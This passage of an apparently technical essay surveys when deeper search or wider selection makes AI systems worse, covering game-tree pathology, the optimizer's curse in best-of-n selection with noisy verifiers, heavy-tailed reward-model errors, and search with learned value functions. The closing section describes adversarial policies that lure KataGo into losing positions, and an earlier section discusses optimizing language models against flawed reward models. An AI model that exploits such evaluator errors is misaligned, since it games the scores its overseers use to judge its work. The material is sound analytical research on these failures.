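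The evaluator affects only the last term of each total, so no total is wrong by more than g^d e. Taking the maximum over many totals doesn't increase this limit. At worst, the agent overrates one action by g^d e and underrates a better one by the same amount, so a single choice costs it at most 2g^d e. It can make such a mistake at every step, but later losses are discounted too. The total loss is therefore at most

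2g^d e × (1 + g + g^2 + …) = 2g^d e/(1 − g).

Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and e = 1. The most the agent could earn is 1/(1 − g), which is 10 when g = 0.9 and 100 when g = 0.99.

| Steps of lookahead | Largest possible loss, g = 0.9 | Largest possible loss, g = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 198 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 181 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 164 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 121 |
| 100 | less than 0.001 | 73 |

With g = 0.9, the limit drops below the maximum possible reward after seven steps of lookahead and soon becomes very small. With g = 0.99, it is not useful until the search is 69 steps deep. Even a useful limit only rules out large losses, so the agent could still do worse with six steps of lookahead than with five.

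One condition is that e must cover the worst error at any state the search can reach. An evaluator that is almost always right but occasionally scores a very bad state as very good therefore has a very large e. The other condition is that g must be below 1. In chess a win counts the same after 20 moves or 60, so g = 1 and the formula gives no limit. The same is true of the partial solutions to mathematics problems described earlier, where a correct answer earns 1 however many steps it takes.

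Without a discount, one choice can still lose at most 2e in value at any depth. This bound is little help in a game with only wins and losses, because a single misjudged position makes e as large as the difference between winning and losing. The errors in Beal's analysis became more frequent up the tree but no larger, so his result and Nau's are consistent with the bound.

### Finding a path across a map

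Pathology was studied mainly in models of two-player games until Bulitko and colleagues showed in 2003 that it could also occur without an opponent. Luštrek's *Pathology in Single-Agent Search* analyses a small artificial tree in which an agent tries to choose the lower-cost of two options. The agent picks the wrong one 46.1% of the time after looking one level ahead and 48.6% of the time after looking two. Its evaluator never overestimates a cost, and its estimates never fall along a path, both properties that designers usually want. Looking further raises the estimated cost of both options, but in this tree it raises the better option's estimate by more, so the two become harder to tell apart.

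Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much*, found the effect in a practical problem, pathfinding. They used five maps from a commercial role-playing game and 1,000 routes whose shortest paths were 90 to 100 units long. The agent searched up to d moves away, walked to the most promising square at the edge of that area, and searched again. Its evaluator estimated the remaining distance as if there were no obstacles. When a search showed that an estimate was too low, the agent raised it, which eventually led it out of dead ends.

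They tried every depth from one to ten and called a route pathological if at least one of the nine increases in depth made the agent's path longer. By this lenient measure, 92.8% of the routes were pathological, and a third of the routes had exactly two such increases. But when they placed the agent on individual squares and checked only its next move, 3.9% of squares were pathological.

To find out where the rest came from, they changed one part of the procedure at a time and counted the routes on which searching deeper raised the share of wrong moves.

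| Procedure | Pathological routes |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 93.7% |
| Original agent, with moves judged on the unrevised estimates | 70.4% |
| New search after every move | 34.7% |
| Randomly chosen squares, no revised estimates | 16.9% |

The biggest reduction in pathology came from searching after every move. In the original procedure, an agent that searches ten steps ahead also walks to the edge of the searched area before searching again. On an open map it examines 441 squares for ten moves, or about 44 per move, while an agent that searches one step ahead examines nine per move. The deeper search therefore has less of an advantage than its depth suggests. Agents with shallow searches also benefit more from earlier corrections to the estimates, because they revisit the same squares more often. Most of the pathology on these maps thus came from what the agent did between searches,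 and relatively little from the extra lookahead.

Luštrek and Bulitko also suspected that the evaluator's optimism contributed to the pathology. An agent that looks for the lowest estimated distance tends to find squares whose distance it has badly underestimated, and a deeper search gives it more squares to choose from. When they reversed every error, so that the evaluator overestimated distances by the same amounts, the share of pathological routes fell to about 86%, though severe cases became more common. The paths were also 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter. No real agent could use this evaluator, because building it requires knowing the true distances, but the result shows that two evaluators with errors of the same size can lead to very different behaviour.

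### When averaging hides the right move

Monte Carlo tree search avoids some of minimax's problems because it averages many scores instead of relying on one leaf, but it can still get worse with more search. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT, the most widely used version. UCT explores the move with the highest sum of its average score and a bonus, which is larger for moves it has tried less often. A constant c controls the size of the bonus.

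They generated artificial games in which every won position has one guaranteed winning move and each alternative loses with a fixed probability, the critical rate. The games were 50 plies deep, so few searches reached the end. They drew the evaluator's scores from the distribution of Stockfish's static evaluations for won and lost chess positions. For each combination of settings, they ran UCT on 500 games with search budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations and measured how its accuracy changed from the 10-iteration baseline.

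When the critical rate was 1, larger search budgets led to worse decisions at every setting Nguyen and Ramanujan tried. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a large exploration bonus. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. Minimax also became pathological in these games when the critical rate was 0.7 or higher, even though Stockfish's evaluations have many possible values. This is evidence against the idea that fine-grained scores are enough to protect a search, and Nguyen and Ramanujan suggest that how a model generates the evaluator's errors also matters.

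They proved that UCT can fail in this way even with a perfect evaluator. In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the evaluator correctly identifies the winning choice right after the first move. Three plies below the winning move, 75% of positions are wins for the program, compared with 62.5% below the losing move. Seven plies below, the figures are 67.2% and 66.4%. If UCT explores both sides evenly, most of the scores it averages come from deep positions, where the two sides look almost the same. These scores are all correct, but they dilute the clear difference between the first moves. Minimax with the same evaluator would choose correctly at any depth.

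The proof needs a very large exploration bonus, with c at about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, even though scores range only from −1 to +1. The experiments found the effect at much lower values of c, but nobody has yet shown that it affects UCT in ordinary games. Chess does contain many positions with critical rates near 1, but the rate varies from position to position, whereas the artificial games kept it constant. UCT also showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's board-splitting game, where minimax had clearly failed.

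## When does picking the highest score pick the wrong candidate?

When a search keeps its highest-scored option, whether that is a chess move, a route across a map or a draft of an answer, the option's score is usually too high. The choice may still be right, because inflated scores and wrong choices have different causes.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. It proves that even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option will on average be too high or, at best, exactly right.

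*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that if each option's estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate is not underestimated on average. That option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is at most as high as the best option's. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the error of the option with the highest estimate averages zero or more.

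The size of the overestimate depends on how many options compete. Suppose n options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. The chance that one error exceeds some level x falls roughly in proportion to e^(−x²/2s²). The largest of n errors should therefore be near the level that any single error has a 1-in-n chance of exceeding. Solving e^(−x²/2s²) = 1/n gives

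x = s√(2 ln n).

For small n this is too high, as a comparison with the exact averages shows.

| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner | s√(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 1.18s |
| 10 | 1.54s | 2.15s |
| 100 | 2.51s | 3.03s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 3.72s |

The overestimate grows without limit but very slowly. Going from ten options to 1,000 only about doubles it.

Shared errors reduce the inflation further. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the decision maker will then pick an overestimated option. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the chance is 50% and the average overestimate is zero. Drafts that one language model writes for one question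 probably share some errors, so the formula likely overstates the inflation for them.

The overestimate also shrinks when the options differ in quality. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports results for three options with evenly spaced true values and estimates with a standard deviation of 1.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate | Chance of picking the best option |
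|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 2006 paper reported an overestimate of only 0.22 for a gap of 1, because of an error in the simulation. The top row has the largest overestimate in the table, but picking the highest score does no harm there because all three options are equally good.

### Inflated scores and good choices

If the evaluator is equally unreliable about every candidate, a sensible correction for the optimizer's curse lowers the high scores but keeps the candidates in the same order. The program should still pick the highest-scoring candidate, but that candidate's expected value is lower than its score.

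Here is an example. A language model writes drafts of which one in five is correct. A correct draft has a true quality of 1 and a wrong draft has a true quality of 0. The evaluator's score is the true quality plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that any draft is correct, 0.2 to 0.8, by how much more often correct drafts receive the observed score than wrong ones do. For a score of y, the odds that the draft is correct are

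0.25 × e^(y − 0.5).

At a score of 3 the odds are about 3 to 1, or 75%, and they keep rising with the score.

Now change one thing. The errors on wrong drafts have a standard deviation of 2, while those on correct drafts still have a standard deviation of 1. Neither kind of draft gets a higher average score than before, but the odds become

0.5 × e^(y²/8 − (y − 1)²/2).

| Score | Chance of being correct, equal noise | Chance of being correct, noisier scores on wrong drafts |
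|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 37% |
| 3 | 75% | 17% |
| 4.5 | 93% | 1.4% |

At a score of 1.5, the two evaluators are almost equally informative, so someone who checked them only on drafts with middling scores would hardly notice a difference. But with the noisier scores, the chance that a draft is correct peaks at a score of about 1.3 and then falls toward zero as the score rises, because a very high score requires a less unusual error on a wrong draft than on a correct one. For example, a score of 4.5 requires an error of 3.5 standard deviations on a correct draft and only 2.25 on a wrong one.

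When a program compares more drafts, the winning score is higher, so the relevant row is further down the table. Calculating how often the highest-scored draft is correct gives these results.

| Drafts compared | Winner correct, equal noise | Winner correct, noisier scores on wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 50% | 19% |
| 100 | 74% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 0.03% |

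When scores for correct and wrong drafts are equally noisy and the program compares 100 drafts, the winning score is typically about 2.9, but the winner's true quality averages only 0.74. Although the score is more than two points too high, the program is nearly four times as likely to have a correct answer as it would be with a single draft. When scores for wrong drafts are noisier, comparing three drafts works best. With 1,000 drafts, about 200 are correct, but the program almost never picks one of them.

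*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the general rule behind these numbers. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the highest-scoring one is correct approaches the share of correct candidates at the very top of the score range. That share is 100% when the scores of correct and wrong candidates have equal normal noise, and zero when the scores of wrong candidates are noisier. It depends on how often each kind of candidate gets an extreme score, so the evaluator's average accuracy doesn't determine it.

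A verifier that only passes or fails each draft has no extreme scores. Suppose it passes 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones, and the program submits a random draft from those that pass. If one draft in five is correct, 18% of all drafts are correct and pass, and 8% are wrong and pass. According to Iyengar's formula, the success rate then rises toward 18/26, or 69%, as the number of drafts grows, and extra drafts never lower it.

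### Noisier scores on bad candidates

We might expect a learned evaluator to be less reliable on bad candidates. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem tend to resemble one another, but wrong ones can contain many kinds of errors, some of which the evaluator may never have seen in training. There is little direct evidence for this. *UniScale* (2026) analysed 105,840 samples covering 210 questions and found that the verifier gave correct answers high scores fairly consistently, while its scores for wrong answers looked more like random scatter. The paper treats this as good news because the verifier was not systematically giving wrong answers high scores. But the example above suggests that random scatter in the scores of wrong answers is enough to ruin a wide search.

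*UniScale* also reports an AUROC of 0.81, which means that a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time. AUROC is a common measure of verifiers, but it can't show whether a wide search is safe. In the example, the equal-noise evaluator has an AUROC of 0.76. The other evaluator would have the same AUROC if the gap in true quality were 1.58 instead of 1, and it would still favour wrong drafts in a large enough pool. When answers to different questions are pooled, an evaluator can also get a good AUROC partly by giving higher scores to all the answers to easy questions, which doesn't help it choose among answers to the same question. When Iyengar compared scores within each task on a set of software-engineering problems, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.75.

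The same effect can occur when people judge one another by results. The title of Denrell and Liu (2012), *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, also fairly describes the right-hand columns above.

### Errors with heavy tails

Wider search can also stop working when the evaluator is equally noisy on all candidates, if very large errors are common enough. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

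Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with a skill of 1 or 0, equally likely. A firm's performance was its skill plus random luck that it kept for life. In every period, the worst-performing 10% of firms left and new ones replaced them. When luck was normally distributed, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When it was heavy-tailed (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom), the share rose at first, then fell back to about 50%, the share among new firms. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

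If the errors in the drafts example follow this heavy-tailed distribution, a draft with a score of 1.5 has a 39% chance of being correct. That chance drops to 33% at a score of 3, 29% at 4.5 and 24% at 10, and keeps falling toward 20%, the rate for a draft picked at random. A very wide search therefore loses the gains of a narrower one, but it does no worse than writing one draft. Noisier scores on wrong drafts push the success rate far below 20%.

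Denrell and colleagues found no decline when they drew each firm's luck anew in every period, because a firm then had to pass many separate tests. Scoring the same text again with a fixed reward model wouldn't help in this way, because the model will normally return the same error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Most of the paper is about training a language model against a reward model, but two of its theorems apply to picking the candidates with high scores. They write a candidate's score as its true quality V plus an independent error X, and calculate the average V among candidates whose score is above a threshold t.

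If the error X is heavy-tailed and the quality V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of candidates scoring above t returns to the average for all candidates as t rises. If X has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, their average quality grows without limit. For example, when quality and error are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a score of 10 most likely comes from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, because two fairly unusual values are more likely together than one extremely unusual value. When errors are heavy-tailed, a high score most likely comes from an ordinary candidate with one enormous error.

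They then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with two open models, one with about 1.4 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion. They also used the larger one to score 16,000 responses written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for the larger model's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text also found no extreme scores. This is mildly reassuring for those two models, but the tests measured total scores without separating error from quality, and no search can cover more than a tiny part of the possible texts.

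Light-tailed errors are also not enough if the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator scores candidates exactly if their quality is above 1 or below −1, and adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to the rest. The scores are right on average at every level of quality. Yet among candidates that score above 4, those with quality between −1 and 1 outnumber those with quality above 4 by more than 500 to 1. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the candidates above it approaches 1, whereas it would keep growing if the errors were independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but a very high score is much more likely for a candidate with quality near 1 than for one with quality near 0.

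Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimizing hard enough against small reward models reduced true quality. Independent, light-tailed errors would not cause this decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect the reward models' errors depended on true quality. They acknowledge other possible explanations, including heavy tails in the models Gao used.

### Scarce correct candidates and systematic errors

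The rarer correct answers are, the stronger the evidence needed to conclude that a high-scoring draft is correct. Under equal noise, a draft that scores 3 has a 75% chance of being correct if one draft in five is correct, but only an 11% chance if one in 100 is. For a score of 4.5, the chances are 93% and 36%. Comparing more drafts still helps, but slowly. If only one draft in 1,000 is correct, about 90% of pools of 100 contain no correct draft for the evaluator to pick.

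When good candidates are scarce, small differences in noise also matter. Suppose 99 candidates have a true quality of 0 and scores with a standard deviation of 1.1, while one better candidate has a true quality of 0.1 and scores with a standard deviation of 1. The better candidate gets the highest score only 0.7% of the time, so a program would do slightly better by choosing at random, which would find it 1% of the time.

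Systematic errors are different because they reliably give a particular kind of candidate too high a score. In Berliner's trapped bishop example from chess, the evaluator missed the same quiet threat every time the search stopped just before it. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a persuasive mistake that raises their scores to around 5. The chance that a pool contains such a draft is about 10% for ten drafts and 63% for 100, and a pool of 1,000 almost certainly contains several. Even if the evaluator were excellent on the other 99% of drafts, a wide search would still usually return one of the bad ones.

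Mistakes like this may be common. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If the judges' errors had been independent, far fewer answers would have fooled that many judges, so something in the answers themselves evidently made them convincing.

### A proposed limit on the number of candidates

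*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses the optimizer's curse to predict how wide a beam search should be. It models one round of selection among n partial solutions, exactly one of which is correct. The correct solution's true quality is higher than that of the others by D, and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation s.

The correct candidate has only one score, so its average error is zero. The best of the n − 1 wrong candidates has the advantage of being the maximum of many scores, which is worth about s√(2 ln(n − 1)). That advantage equals the quality gap when

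n = 1 + e^(D²/2s²).

Dalal and colleagues call this the largest useful number of candidates. It rises very quickly as the scorer improves.

| Quality gap divided by noise (D/s) | Predicted limit on candidates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 91 |
| 4 | 2,982 |

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that there is exactly one correct candidate, however large the pool. In this model, going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 90 wrong ones and no correct ones, so the program inevitably picks the correct one less often. A language model that writes more drafts would normally write more correct ones too. In the equal-noise example above, D/s is 1 and the formula gives a limit of 2.6 candidates, but the success rate keeps rising, from 34% with three drafts to 86% with 1,000.

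Even under the model's own assumptions, passing the limit doesn't make picking the highest score worse than picking at random. With D/s = 2 and eight candidates, just below the limit, the correct one has the highest score about 71% of the time, while a random choice would find it 12.5% of the time. With 100 candidates, far beyond the limit, the figures are 32% and 1%. Dalal and colleagues partly accept this point by describing their limit as conservative, since a pool may contain several correct candidates and a beam search keeps more than one. But a conservative limit shows only where search should still be safe, so it doesn't support their further claim that going beyond it degrades performance.

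They tested their theory on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic, using three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At a beam width of k, the search generated k continuations for each of k partial solutions and kept the k highest-scoring of the resulting k² candidates. Widths ranged from 1, where the search made no selection, to 4, where it chose among 16.

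They compared two scorers. One was perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and each model gave higher scores to the solutions it predicted better. The other was a PRM trained on mathematics.

| Scorer | Language model | Accuracy at width 1 | Accuracy at width 4 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen | 71.3% | 71.4% | +0.1 |
| Perplexity | Llama | 59.7% | 54.3% | −5.4 |
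| Perplexity | Mistral | 42.4% | 38.5% | −3.9 |
| PRM | Qwen | 71.7% | 75.1% | +3.4 |
| PRM | Llama | 59.2% | 65.4% | +6.2 |
| PRM | Mistral | 42.3% | 51.2% | +8.9 |

Whether the same search with the same language model helped therefore depended on the scorer, which is the best-supported result in the study. The declines under perplexity are less certain. The standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, so if we treat the results at the two widths as independent, the declines are about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors. The gains with the PRM are around two standard errors. Because the same questions appear at every width, comparing the widths question by question might give clearer results in either direction.

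With the PRM, all three models were most accurate at width 4, though Mistral's accuracy dipped at width 3. The study therefore never reached the width at which searching wider with the PRM starts to do harm, and the predicted limit for that scorer remains untested. Dalal and colleagues say that finding it would take wider beams, but a single run on one subject at width 4 already took about a week on one high-end graphics processor.

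The perplexity results don't test the formula very well either. Dalal and colleagues say that D and s cannot be observed directly, and they did not estimate either for these scorers before running the searches. They inferred a limit of about two candidates for perplexity from the fact that wider beams didn't help.

Dalal and colleagues also looked for the cause in individual searches by Mistral on high-school biology questions. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the two best candidates had nearly the same perplexity score, so the choice between them was close to random. In each of 25 cases where the program answered correctly at width 1 and wrongly at width 4, the wrong solution had the better score. The researchers take this as a sign of the predicted bias, but a search that selects for high scores tends to return higher-scoring solutions whether they are right or wrong.

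If the declines for Llama and Mistral are real, equally noisy scores can't easily explain them. When scoring errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every candidate, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct, so at any single choice the highest-scored candidate is more likely to be correct than a random one. Doing worse than no selection requires something else, such as noisier scores for wrong steps or a systematic bias toward them. Perplexity could well have such a bias, since it favors text that is predictable to the model, and a familiar mistake can be more predictable than an unusual but correct step.

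## What happens when agents search with a learned value function?

Before their work on language models, Hallak and Dalal had found a similar problem in video games. In *Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021), they and their colleagues took agents that already achieved superhuman scores at Atari games and let them look ahead before every action. The search ran on an exact copy of the game, so it had the correct next state and reward for every action it tried. In several games the agents' scores still fell, sometimes to the level of random play.

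Each agent's evaluator is a value function, a neural network that has learned from experience to estimate the total discounted reward still to come.

### Adding search to trained Atari agents

The agents were publicly available copies of Rainbow, a learning program, trained on 50 million frames of each game. Rainbow normally takes the action with the highest estimated value, without searching. Hallak and colleagues added the search that the guarantee for discounted lookahead covers, which tries every sequence of d actions and uses the evaluator only on the final states. The guarantee is weak if the evaluator makes large errors on even a few of those states.

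A frame from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, illustrates the failure. The ball is dropping and the paddle should go left. The agent's estimates for that frame correctly rank Left first. But when the search looks one step ahead and scores the four resulting states, the state after Left gets the lowest score, so the agent moves the paddle right.

The agent had learned to go left in frames like this one, so it had seen many states that follow Left and few that follow the other actions. It correctly gave the state after Left a low score, because it was close to losing the game. It scored the other three states closer to the average, which was too high, because it had little experience of them. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases an evaluator was trained on and those it scores.

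Two measurements suggest that the problem goes beyond one frame. The first is the Bellman error, which is how much the estimate for an action changes after one real step of the game. Over 200 episodes, the average error was 1.5 times lower for the agent's own choices than for other actions in Breakout, and two times lower in Frostbite. The second is how often the agent and a one-step search choose the same action. They chose the same action in only 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite.

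Both rates are lower than chance. A random pick would match the agent's choice 25% of the time among Breakout's four actions and 5.6% of the time among Frostbite's 18. Noisier scores for unfamiliar actions can explain much of the shortfall. If all four Breakout actions were equally good and the scores for the three unfamiliar ones were 1.5 times as noisy, the agent's choice would score highest about 20% of the time. But a well-trained agent's choice should usually be better than the alternatives, which would raise that figure. The observed 18% is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator also overrated unfamiliar states on average, as it did in the Breakout frame.

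### How the bias grows with depth

With A actions and d steps there are A^d sequences, each ending in a state that the evaluator scores. Suppose these states are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation s. By the optimizer's curse, the highest of n such scores is too high by about s√(2 ln n). Here n is A^d, so ln n is d ln A. The search also multiplies each score by g^d, where g is the discount per step. The overestimate is therefore about

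g^d s √(2d ln A).

Here are some values for four actions and s = 1.

| Steps of lookahead | Overestimate, g = 0.99 | Overestimate, no discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 11.8 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 23.5 |

The first row is too high, since the largest of four errors averages only 1.03, but the formula is closer for deeper trees. With g = 0.99, the overestimate grows until the search is about 50 steps deep, then shrinks. A tree that deep would have about 10^30 leaves, so searching deeper increases the overestimate at any depth a program could search in full. Without a discount, the overestimate keeps growing with depth.

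An overestimate does no harm if it is the same for every action. In the model used by Hallak and colleagues, overestimation favours actions the agent would not normally take, for two reasons. The agent's usual action leads to A^(d−1) of the leaves and the other actions share the rest, so together the others have more chances of an inflated score. Their scores are also noisier, because the agent rarely visited the states they lead to in training. The number of actions matters too, and Frostbite, which has the most, suffered the biggest drop.

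The model probably exaggerates the effect of depth because it treats every leaf's error as independent. Suppose each action in Breakout moves the paddle one notch left, one notch right or not at all. Ten steps then give about a million sequences, but the paddle can end in only 21 places. If the evaluator makes much the same error whenever the paddle ends in the same place, the number of independent errors is closer to 21 than to a million. The overestimate at ten steps would then be about 2.2 instead of 4.8.

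The model also fails to explain one of the main experimental results, that scores fell most with one step of lookahead. Hallak and colleagues say their analysis supports this result, but the theorem they cite is about their corrected search. For plain search, if unfamiliar actions have scores twice as noisy as the agent's own, the bias toward them in the four-action model grows from about 1.7 at one step to 3.0 at four. The mismatch is likely because the model assumes that the rewards along the way carry no useful information. In a real game, a deeper search includes more of those rewards exactly, which may have offset some of the extra bias.

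### A penalty for unfamiliar actions

Hallak and colleagues corrected the search by subtracting a penalty from the score of every first action other than the one the agent would have taken without searching. The penalty equals the difference between the two expected overestimates, which depends on the noise in each group of scores. They estimate that noise from the Bellman errors at the first step, which the search already computes, so the correction adds almost no computation.

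With the correction, scores rose steadily with search depth in every game tested. At four steps, the deepest search, the corrected agent more than doubled the original agent's score in several games and reached roughly five times its score in BeamRider. Corrected search outperformed plain search in every game except Asteroids, where the two worked equally well.

The theory did not fully determine the size of the penalty, and the researchers multiplied it by a constant and tried different values. Setting the constant to zero gives plain search, while a very large value makes the agent ignore the search and act as it did without it. A well-chosen constant should do about as well as the better of the two. But the corrected search did much better than either in most games, which tuning alone would not guarantee, so the search must have produced useful information that the noise had obscured.

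### Training with the search

Hallak and colleagues got a different result when they used search during training as well as afterwards. They trained agents from scratch with DQN, a simpler method than Rainbow, and used search without a penalty. Each agent trained for two days on the same hardware. The scores below are averages over 200 test episodes, and the figures without search come from published results at a comparable stage of training.

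| Game | No search | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,664 | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 |
| Breakout | 377 | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,398 | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 |
| Space Invaders | 1,132 | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 |
| Video Pinball | 163,720 | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 |

The paper describes the gains as increasing at every depth, but they dip at three steps in Breakout and at four in Video Pinball. Four steps still beat one step in all five games, even though the slower searches left time for much less practice. In two days, the agents without search saw about 30 million frames, while those searching four steps ahead saw about one million. These agents differ from the Rainbow agents in more than their use of search, so the comparison doesn't isolate that factor. But it fits the explanation that the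 evaluator had learned from the states its own search led to.

AlphaZero, the program that learned chess, Go and shogi from the rules alone, uses the same arrangement. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes the cycle. For each position, a neural network outputs a policy (a probability for every move) and a value (the expected result). Monte Carlo tree search uses both to choose moves in games the program plays against itself. The network then learns to predict which moves the search visited most and who won the game.

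If the value network overrates some kind of position, the search will steer games toward it, the program will lose more of those games than the network predicted, and training will lower its estimate of those positions. Training couldn't correct Rainbow's evaluator in this way, because the search came only after training had ended.

The policy also limits how far the search strays from familiar positions. At each position, AlphaZero and its successors explore the move with the highest value of

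Q + c P √N/(1 + n),

where Q is the move's average score so far, P its probability under the policy, N the number of visits to the position and n the number of visits to the move. The constant c is about 1.25 in a small search. After 100 visits, a move that the search hasn't tried gets a bonus of about 1.3 if the policy gives it a 10% chance but only 0.13 if the policy gives it 1%. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, the second bonus is small enough that the search may leave the move alone. The bonus grows with the square root of N, so a much larger search will eventually try it.

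This cycle corrects only the errors that come up in its own games. If the search avoids a position, no game continues from it and the network gets no result to learn from. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives a chess example in which the network scored a position as level (0.004) although it was badly losing (−0.82). Ordinary search did not visit the position, so self-play would have left the mistake in place. The paper proposes a modified search that steers toward positions the network misjudges, so that the next round of training can correct those errors.

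Errors can also feed back into training, since the network learns from searches that relied on its earlier mistakes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared a standard AlphaZero program with exact solutions to simple games, including Chomp. Adding another training signal made the program play much closer to the exact solutions, so the usual cycle of search and learning had probably limited its play.

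### Searching with learned rules

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, also has to learn how the game works. It trains a model that predicts the rewards, values and policies that follow a sequence of actions, but not what the board or screen will look like. Searching deeper therefore makes MuZero rely more on its model's predictions, whereas AlphaZero follows the exact rules at any depth. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that the model is trained on the agent's own play, so we might expect it to be less accurate about actions the agent rarely takes.

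In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested this by training 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and 20 to play Breakout. They then compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real game gave.

Predictions a step or two ahead were very accurate when the agent followed its usual behaviour, but errors grew with longer sequences of actions. He et al. then checked every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the other two. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error generally was. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better behaviour that the same agent learned later. A search that uses such a model may fail to select a better plan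 when it finds one.

To see how this affects search, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts, so that the results would depend mainly on the model. They ran the search both with the learned policy guiding it and with every action equally likely. Without the policy, search with the learned model had some success in the pole task but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The same unguided search did far better in the pole task when it used the real rules, so the model's errors caused part of the shortfall.

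When the policy guided the search, searching with the learned model improved on the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but by much less than searching with the real rules. In Breakout it never did better than the policy. In the pole task, He and colleagues found that the model's errors along the paths explored were smaller when the policy guided the search. They conclude that the policy both saves time and keeps the search where the model is reliable. But this also makes the search less likely to find anything very different from what the agent already does.

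These tests left out MuZero's value network, and the complete program gained substantially from search in the same three tasks. But an earlier study by Jessica Hamrick and others, which He and colleagues cite, found that in most domains, searching after training added little to the policy alone, even with a large budget. Search helped mainly during training, by producing better examples for the policy to learn from. If the policy is already close to optimal in a domain, search can't improve it much.

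### Can search repair blind spots?

Search can correct a network's initial choice of move if later positions are easier to evaluate. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied chess puzzles that the final layer of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, gets wrong. When the program ran the search it uses in training, the correct move was the most visited in 99.4% of these puzzles. The policy ranked the wrong move first, but the value estimates for the positions the search reached were accurate enough to correct the mistake.

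Search can also sometimes overcome bad values. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem where saving a group of stones requires two rare patterns. The value network badly misjudged several positions along the way, probably because it had seen few such patterns in training. As the search explored further, it gradually revised its average values and solved the problem.

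Neither case involved an opponent trying to exploit the network's errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to exploit the errors of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary could query KataGo's network during training and learned only from games against KataGo. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but it lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group.

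The table shows how often the adversary won as KataGo searched more. A visit is one cycle of Monte Carlo tree search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

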